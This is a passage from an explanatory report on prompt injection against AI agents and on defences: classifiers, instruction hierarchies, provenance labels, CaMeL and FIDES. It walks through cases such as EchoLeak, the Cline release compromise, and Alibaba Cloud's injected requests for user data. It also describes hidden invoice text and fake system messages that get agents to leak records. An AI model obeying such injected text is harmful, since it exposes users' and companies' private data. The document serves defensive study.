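The best-known real case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker with no account on the system could extract internal data by sending a single email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to do anything, and it crossed the boundary between a stranger's message and the private material in Copilot's context. It got past Microsoft's existing safeguards, which included a classifier to detect injected instructions.

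The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could work against a widely used product, though there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

An attack on the coding agent Cline went further. Cline's developers used a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort issues filed on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against that agent as one step toward obtaining credentials to publish Cline's software. On February 17, 2026, the attacker used a valid token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. The boundary in this case lay between outsiders' messages and the company's release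 process.

The unauthorized version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program users had not asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the version was otherwise identical to the previous release and stayed available for about eight hours. Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The attacker could presumably have added something much worse. Ordinary zero trust would have helped, because an agent that sorts bug reports does not need a path to the publishing credentials.

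The most recent case has no intruder at all. In early December 2026, a developer reported that ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud had started to return instructions for the AI agent that was making them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes what the instructions asked for:

- the user's login name, the email address attached to their code and their public IP address
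- the agent's name and model
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such responses. It said a high rate of calls had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and promised to stop returning these measures as prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent supplied anything. Another user could not reproduce the behavior. The developer also got the same response to a single request, which does not fit well with the high-traffic explanation.

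The developer had confirmed that the server's certificate was valid. The Hacker News points out that a valid certificate shows that a response came from the provider's systems, not that its instructions are safe to follow. In the invoice example, one could still blame the supplier's weak mail security, but Alibaba Cloud's responses came from the genuine service, over a secure connection, to a customer who had asked for data. A company that lets its agent follow whatever an authenticated service returns is trusting that service with the agent's permissions as well as with the data.

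Three cases are too few to show how common such attacks are. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections in its scans of public web pages rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a relative increase and does not show how many of the attacks worked. Google also did not scan email or private documents, which are the main worry for an accounts payable department.

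### Assumed breach and limited damage

A defender of zero trust can answer that prompt injection doesn't refute it, because zero trust is meant to limit how far an attacker with valid credentials can get, not to ensure that everyone with valid credentials behaves well. Rose and colleagues state that such an attacker, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account can reach. They give the example of someone who controls a personnel officer's account and computer and opens the employee database. They also note that attackers who want money may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's.

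By that standard, the accounts payable agent did quite well. The attacker obtained one supplier's payment history, but the agent could not open the other suppliers' records, change a bank account or send money without the finance manager's approval. If the template rule had been in place, the email would not have gone out. A defender could reasonably say that the company caused the leak by relaxing that rule, and that the remedy is to apply least privilege more strictly.

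Rose and colleagues also anticipated the confused deputy in a short warning about "non-person entities" that manage network security. They wrote that an attacker may "induce or coerce" such a program to perform a task the attacker has no right to perform. But they considered false alarms and missed attacks the biggest risk. They recommended regular retuning to address those errors, but offered no specific remedy for a tricked program.

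Least privilege works best for agents with narrow jobs. It helps less when the task requires private records, text from outsiders and a way to send messages, which is the same combination an attacker wants. Removing any one of these makes the agent safer, but a person may then have to do the work. "Assume breach" also applies slightly differently to prompt injection. When a criminal steals an account, the company can shut them out by cancelling the credentials, but an agent issued new credentials will still open the invoice containing the injected instructions and may follow them again.

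The principles of zero trust still apply: give no credit for network location, grant few rights for a short time, check each action outside the model and plan for an attacker who is already inside. That planning now has to cover the agent's own context window. However, each access decision has to use more information. For an agent's tool call, the trust algorithm also needs data on who wrote the text the model had read by then, where the contents of the call came from and who may see them. It also needs the task the user set, in a form that the model cannot rewrite.

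With the information that the message contained ledger data and that the model wrote it after reading text from outside the company, the gateway could have held back the reply to the paper supplier. The same rule would also hold back many legitimate replies, since a good answer to a question about a bill often contains ledger data.

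## Screening content and training models to resist injection

The checks on the poisoned invoice verified the sender, the agent and the action, but not the text of the invoice. They applied "verify explicitly", the first of Microsoft's zero trust principles, only to identities and permissions. Developers have tried to extend the principle to content with the methods that David C discusses: detecting injected text, marking which passages are data, and training models to prioritize developers' instructions. None of these methods is guaranteed to work, but developers can measure how often each one does.

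### Scanning text before the model reads it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train one to screen for prompt injection using examples of injected and ordinary text. When the accounts payable agent opens an invoice, the surrounding software first extracts all the text, including anything a clerk would not see, and passes it to the classifier. The classifier returns a score for how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the software can withhold the invoice, send it to a clerk or cut out the suspicious passage. Otherwise, the software adds the invoice to the agent's context window.

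The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend injection filters and "semantic analysis" to detect malicious instructions. They want controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including user requests and the results of tool calls. They also recommend ordinary input validation, in which software rejects data that does not have the expected form, without needing a model. If the agent receives an order number through a field that accepts only eight digits, nobody can put a sentence in it, but most of what suppliers write does not fit into such fields.

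Choosing the threshold is the hard part. A low threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate mail, which can look suspicious. For example, a supplier correcting a mistake may well write "please disregard our previous invoice and pay this one instead".

Even a small rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless documents, and a large company runs a million documents through it:

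1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 false alarms

At five minutes each, the false alarms would take staff more than 400 hours to review. If 100 other documents contained real attacks and the classifier caught 95 of them, fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be genuine. Reviewers would probably start dismissing alarms out of habit, much as users do with permission prompts. But a department that receives only 200 invoices a day would get about one false alarm daily, which a clerk can easily check.

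The average of 5,000 holds if the company's documents resemble the ones used to measure the rate, even if the alarms are not independent. But the alarms may come in clusters. If a big supplier's new invoice template contains a phrase that looks like an injection, the classifier may flag every invoice from that supplier on the same morning.

Like the agent itself, a classifier can't tell from the wording whether a request for a list of past payments comes from a supplier or a thief. OpenAI has moved toward this view, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). In March 2026 the company compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal talks an employee into something, rather than treating it as a simple input-filtering problem. Early attacks gave the model blunt orders, which are easier to spot than a plausible story.

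### Marking text from outsiders

Another approach, called spotlighting, lets the text through but labels it. The software tracks which tool returned a passage, so it can put special markers around the invoice or replace every space in it with an unusual character. Developers then instruct the model to treat marked text as information and never as a command. Some versions mark the trusted text instead. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, at the end of the model's input.

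Both defenses are easy to add because they change only the prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates as low as 1 percent for them against AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks.

Marking provides only part of what zero trust requires. Ordinary code applies the label, so the label can be as reliable as a sender's address or a token, but the response to it depends on the model. Under the joint guidance, agents should likewise "consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". A policy enforcement point would refuse a forbidden request, whereas a model only weighs the label along with everything else it has read.

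### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the model to give labels more weight. An instruction hierarchy, like the ranking in Codex, typically puts the developers' standing instructions first, then the user's request, then tool output. The joint guidance recommends structuring prompts around such a hierarchy.

To teach a model to follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones, developers build training examples in which the two conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to email the user's contacts. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction in the page. The examples also have to include harmless instructions that the model should follow, or it may learn to ignore everything in a document, including the due date on an invoice.

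OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a version of this training in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes attacks and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's separate tests of direct and indirect attacks, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of the direct attacks and 99.79 percent of the indirect ones. The earlier figure for indirect attacks was 96.23 percent.

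*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model of the same generation, also resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks worked on Sol, which is noticeably worse than Astra's 1 in 480 if the two tests were comparable. A company that uses a strong model for its main agent and a cheaper one for the sub-agent that reads the mail should therefore check the cheaper model's figures, because the attacker's text reaches that model first.

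Direct attacks are probably easier to resist because the developers' instructions outrank the user's, so the model knows which to follow when they conflict. In indirect attacks, the user has often asked the agent to act on a document, and the model has to work out which of the document's contents belong to the task.

### How well leading models resist

Researchers have measured resistance to injection systematically for only a few years. AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the Progent and NOMOS results, was released in 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks raised the attack success rate from 11 to 81 percent, and allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average from 57 to 80 percent. The model is now long out of date, but the tests showed how much a result depends on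 the attacker's effort and the number of attempts allowed.

Attackers who adapt to a defense have beaten most published defenses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent ones, with attack success rates above 90 percent for most, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Models have improved considerably since then. The most useful recent figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark for indirect injection allows several attempts at each scenario and counts the model as having failed if any attempt works. OpenAI's version used 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026 and covered coding, general tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen like a person. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Claude figures that Anthropic published with Opus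 5 in July.

| Model | Who published the figure | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |

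Comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between the two, because the companies may have used different selections of attacks and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Both companies cut the rate by more than half from one model to the next, so upgrading may help a customer more than any filter it could add itself. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. It also names a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify. This is worrying in an agent that reads invoices, since anyone can write "the finance manager has already approved this" on one.

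Results also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that none of 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

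Injection attacks can also succeed in coding environments. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts, and that safeguards reduced the rate to 2.09 percent. The comparable figure for Fable 5 was 0.41 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. A company should look for a test that resembles its own agent's work. The accounts payable agent reads attachments and calls a few tools, so a result from a coding environment is weak evidence of how well it would resist injection.

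Some published attack success rates are now zero. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 withstood every attack across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, and the sample is not random because real attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well Claude Code's auto mode resists injection, and the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, and one working attack does not mean that most attacks work, but an attacker needs only one. Heaton thinks the firm's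 result supported a much narrower claim than a buyer might assume, though he does not think it was dishonest.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* likewise reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor designed the benchmark and sells security services, so it has a reason to find weaknesses, just as the model developers have a reason to report that their models resist attacks.

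### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate per attempt can look reassuring until someone keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A defense that stops 99 percent of attacks would fail at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63 percent of the time, and sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

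Independence means that the result of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. Real attempts rarely meet this condition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model: strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within 10 and 63 percent within 100. The formula would predict about 38 percent within 10 attempts and 99 percent within 100. (That the observed rate for 100 attempts is also 63 percent is a coincidence.)

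One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 2 percent chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43 percent of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the second half. Repeating the same text has a similar effect, since a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again.

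The formula can also understate the risk because it treats attempts as independent. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Risks are linked across companies that use the same model in the same way, because an attacker can test a message privately until it works and then send it to all of them. If 100 such companies each faced an independent 1 percent risk, one would be hit on average, but a tested message could hit most of them.

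A buyer can't calculate long-run risk from a single-attempt rate, or compare one company's single-attempt rate with another's rate over 15 attempts. OpenAI's 0.21 percent failure rate for Astra and Gray Swan's 8.5 percent rate for the same model are both accurate, but they come from tests that used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts.

### A filter is not an access control

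Security specialists disagree more about how much to rely on content screening than about whether to use it. The joint guidance says input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks, and tells organizations to use several overlapping layers of defense.

The measurements support using screening as one layer. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 stopped about 70 percent of the single attempts that would otherwise have worked. Stopping attacks leaves the company with fewer incidents to clean up, and an alarm can warn it that someone is attempting one. Screening and training also help with a hijacked agent's false statements to a clerk, which the gateway does not check.

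The opposing view is that organizations too often treat such measures as permissions. *The Unreliable Agent* (2026) states, "A prompt is an influence. A permission system is a constraint." Anthropic's e-book makes the same distinction between soft and hard boundaries.

OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8 percent of the relevant tests. With the policy in its instructions, the rate fell to 4.3 percent. The policy helped the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol more, cutting its rate from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. But a bank would not accept a payment limit that failed 4 times in 100, even on deliberately difficult cases.

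Developers can measure a filter's failure rate only against the attacks they have, and a new attack can suddenly raise it from zero to 60 percent or more. Although every security control is probabilistic, the chance of guessing a cryptographic key is calculable and tiny, and clever wording does not improve it. Critics of filters are right about this weakness, and better models have not removed it so far. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

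A company can still use a classifier's score in an access decision, as long as the score is used only to remove rights. If the classifier flags an invoice as suspicious, the policy decision point could withdraw the agent's email and payment tools and pass the invoice to a clerk. A clean score should not give the agent extra rights, and every payment should still go through the usual checks.

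## Tracking where data came from and limiting what it can influence

A classifier can only estimate from an invoice's wording whether it is dangerous, but the software that fetched the invoice has a record of which mailbox it came from. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have worked on since the 1970s, uses such facts. The software attaches a provenance label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it. It updates the labels as the agent combines data and checks them before each tool call. The labels provide the information that the policy decision point lacked when it approved the reply to the paper supplier: whose words the model had read and whose data the reply contained.

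### Labels and the two checks

A label has two parts. Integrity records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and in the simplest version it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Confidentiality records who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels combine. Write I(x) for the integrity of x, with "untrusted" ranking below "trusted", and R(x) for the set of people who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

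I(z) = min(I(x), I(y))

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The result has the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality of anything that went into it. The rule is cautious because a language model mixes everything in its context window. The software cannot tell which passage led to which word of the output, so it gives the output the label of the whole context.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to reply to some unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the only people allowed to read anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied to him.

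Before a tool call, the policy decision point can now ask two things:

- May this data influence the action? A consequential call, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the model chose it and filled in its arguments using trusted data alone.
- May this recipient see the data? A message goes out only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

The check on recipients limits leaks, but a hijacked agent could still pay the wrong person. The check on influence covers that case.

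### The poisoned invoice with labels

In the earlier attack, text hidden in the paper supplier's invoice got the accounts payable agent to email the company's payment history to a mailbox the attacker controlled. With labels, the same data looks like this:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice | Untrusted | Department and paper supplier |
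| Order | Trusted | Department and paper supplier |
| Payment history | Trusted | Department |
| Reply, written after reading all of these | Untrusted | Department |

The agent can still look up the payment history, because the lookup changes nothing and sends nothing out of the company. The gateway then refuses to send the email, because the supplier is not among the reply's permitted readers and because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Both checks work even if the hidden text is never detected as an attack.

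The check on recipients is only as good as the label on the payment history. Someone at the company might reasonably decide that a supplier may see the payments it received. The reply would then pass the check, and the attacker would read it in the supplier's mailbox.

If the check on influence applied to every email, the agent could never answer a supplier after reading an invoice. Microsoft's more lenient sample policy for chat messages allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel may already read the content, and otherwise requires human approval. Under this policy, the agent could send a reply based on the invoice and the order without approval. But once the payment history is in the context window, even a one-line thank-you is labeled "department only" and needs approval.

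Each argument also needs its own label. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compares two calls that send a message. In one, the user chose the recipient and the body comes from a web page. In the other, the web page determined the recipient too. If the whole call has only one label, a policy has to block both or allow both. Labeling each argument lets the policy require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted body.

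### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps labels separate by never showing outside data to the model that makes the decisions. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no emails or records at this point. For the clerk's question about the high bill, the program might be:

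```
invoice  = read_mail(task.invoice)
orders   = query_ledger(task.supplier, "orders")
payments = query_ledger(task.supplier, "payments")
answer   = reader("Why is the bill higher than the order?",
                  invoice, orders, payments)
send_email(ledger.email(task.supplier), answer)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, with a label listing the data's sources and permitted readers. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, here called `reader`, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the model's answer in another labeled variable, which the planning model never sees. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny"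 with a reason.

Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to email the payment history to a new address. The quarantined model reads this but cannot send email, and the planning model has already written the program, so the attacker cannot add a step. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

The attacker can still influence what the quarantined model returns. The program above gives that model the payment history, so the hidden text could make it copy the history into its answer, which the last line sends to the supplier. Splitting the models does not prevent this leak, but the labels do, because the answer inherits "department only" from the payments and the policy blocks the email. If the planning model had left out the third line, the answer would contain only data the supplier may see, and the email would go out.

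All this increases CaMeL's token use. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as an agent with no defense.

The loss of useful work is harder to estimate because published figures come from different software versions, models and settings. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to run on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67 and 71 percent of them with its policies switched off, and 37.5 percent with either model when the policies were on. Both sets of researchers were promoting their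 own alternatives, but they agree that CaMeL is very hard to attack and that enforcing its policies greatly reduces how much work a company can automate.

### FIDES: hide only what would lower the label

FIDES (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. It tracks a label for the whole context window. When a tool returns data that would make this label worse, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date in plain text but only a placeholder for its body.

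The model can then do one of three things with the variable. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example, when a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague. It can have a quarantined model summarize the contents, and the summary goes into a new variable. Or it can open the variable, which puts the text into the context window and marks everything that follows as untrusted.

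Costa and colleagues also propose a way for the agent to learn a little from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar entry if there is one. The agent asks the quarantined model whether there is a request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but one bit cannot contain an instruction, so the policy can let the agent act on it. The meeting's details go into the calendar through a second variable that the planning model does not read.

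The FIDES paper tested its system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent, running both with and without the label checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
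| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The security guarantee comes from the checks, since FIDES without them let 21 attacks through. Hiding data in variables helps the agent complete more tasks when the checks are on. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES with checks completed about 50 percent of tasks, compared with about 42 percent for the ordinary agent with checks. Both were well below the 84 percent that the ordinary agent completed without any protection.

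The zeros depend partly on the researchers' judgment. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks. When the researchers inspected successes like these, they found that AgentDojo had counted some even though the policy blocked the tool, and that others broke no policy or only changed some text. They also left the enforced yes-or-no format out of this test, so the results don't show how well that format works.

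A better model helps FIDES complete more tasks. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent when both had checks. GPT-4o often mixed up the variables' names or failed to query the quarantined model when it could have. Both models are old, and current ones would presumably lose fewer tasks, but they still could not complete those that the policy forbids, such as making whatever payment a file specifies.

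Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. If the model obeys, the file comes back labeled "private". The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a human. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental label checks in GitHub's command-line coding agent and on labels in its MCP server.

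### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. One arises when a program skips a line. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" if the customer's balance is below some threshold. If the balance is high, the program never runs that line, so the variable keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An email sent only when the variable is "yes" would leak that information. CaMeL also treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string. And when a policy blocked a program, CaMeL's retry loop, which is outside the tracked part, could try again, so an attacker might extract a secret one bit at a time.

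Their answer is a small programming language whose label tracking they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. An agent written in it, Randori, first practices on made-up data until its program works, then runs the program on real data. The planning model can also "endorse" a flow of untrusted data, meaning that it declares in advance that the task requires it. These are the results on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with successful attacks counted over the runs that finished:

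| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

There are only 16 different tasks, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance, though the gap between Randori and CaMeL with policies is more convincing. Garby and colleagues also point out that about two thirds of the attacks need a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning before reading defeats most of them without any labels. A high score on the full set is therefore weaker evidence that the labels work than it seems.

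CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents work together. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent asks one agent to query a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL without additional policies. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent correctly kept the summary in a variable, then inserted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's text and added the email to its plan.

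Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In their fix, agents send each other trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the data keeps its labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with the fix. The last two differ little on average, but the applicant example shows that individually secure agents may not be secure together. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

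Other successors to CaMeL check the agent's program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL program into a model of all the paths it could take, then test those paths against rules about the order of actions. For example, a security team might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. The check detects it before any tool runs, and the planning model can use the failing path to repair its program. Because the check simplifies loops, it can reject a safe program.

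*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Scala compiler to stop agents from leaking classified data. The system puts the data in a wrapper, and the agent can apply only functions that cannot write files or contact the network. Code that would leak the data does not compile. This holds even if the model itself is malicious, which is a stronger assumption than CaMeL makes about its planning model. Garby and colleagues cite one successful attack in 1,926 trials of this system.

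Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova's *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools for a model that reads untrusted text. A sub-agent can still call tools after reading a web page, but reading the page changes its label, and labels determine which calls are allowed. The gain was small in their test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, their system completed 8 tasks with policies, compared with 7 for CaMeL, and 15 without policies.

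### Simpler rules for designers

Many companies will not rebuild their agents around labels, but they can still design them so that untrusted input, once taken in, cannot trigger a consequential action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out this principle and describes six ways to build a more limited agent that follows it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limit the agent because they doubt that a general-purpose one can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

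| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | An attacker can change what goes into a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
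| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | An attacker can falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | An attacker can falsify values here too |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Retrieved data can still contain instructions |

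The accounts payable department could use map-reduce for its morning invoices. A model reads each invoice separately and returns only an amount, and ordinary code rejects anything that isn't a number. A malicious invoice could still misstate its own total, which a supplier can already do by sending a wrong bill, but it could not affect any other invoice.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a still simpler rule, that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison addresses people who connect tools from different suppliers through MCP, because no supplier can secure a combination that the user put together. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public bug reports, read private code and publish changes. Even loading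 an image from a web address may send data out, since the address can contain the stolen text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and extends it beyond theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
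- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change data or communicate externally should work only under the supervision of a human or some other reliable check. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details reads untrusted input and has private data, so the user confirms every booking. A research assistant that browses freely reads untrusted pages and can send data to outside sites, so it runs in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that works on production systems can access and change them, so the company filters what it reads by author.

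The accounts payable agent has all three properties. The finance manager approves its payments, but nobody approves its emails. Meta suggests, among other things, letting an email agent write only to trusted recipients. This would not have stopped the poisoned invoice attack, which used the supplier's own address. Having a clerk read each reply before approving it would work better.

Both rules are much coarser than labels because they treat a session as one unit instead of tracking which data went where, but a team can apply them in an afternoon with a list of the agent's tools. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or misinformation in its answers. Meta also concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve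 its actions.

### Where labels stop helping, and what the designers reply

Some tasks require the agent to follow untrusted text, such as a bill it has to pay. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right sequence of tool calls depends on the data in 44 percent of the banking tasks, 43 percent of the Slack tasks, and 5 percent of the office tasks. A strict policy blocks many of these tasks, and the designers regard that as correct behavior.

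Without policies, a capable model may find a way around the restriction. When the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, its planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. The program was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but an attacker could still choose which tools it called by writing the instructions in the file.

Randori addresses this problem by letting the agent endorse flows. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5 percent without it. But both successful attacks on Randori came through an endorsed flow. The user had asked the agent to make a payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't decide such cases, because the software would have to judge whether the request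 is genuine. They note that CaMeL's developers took the same position.

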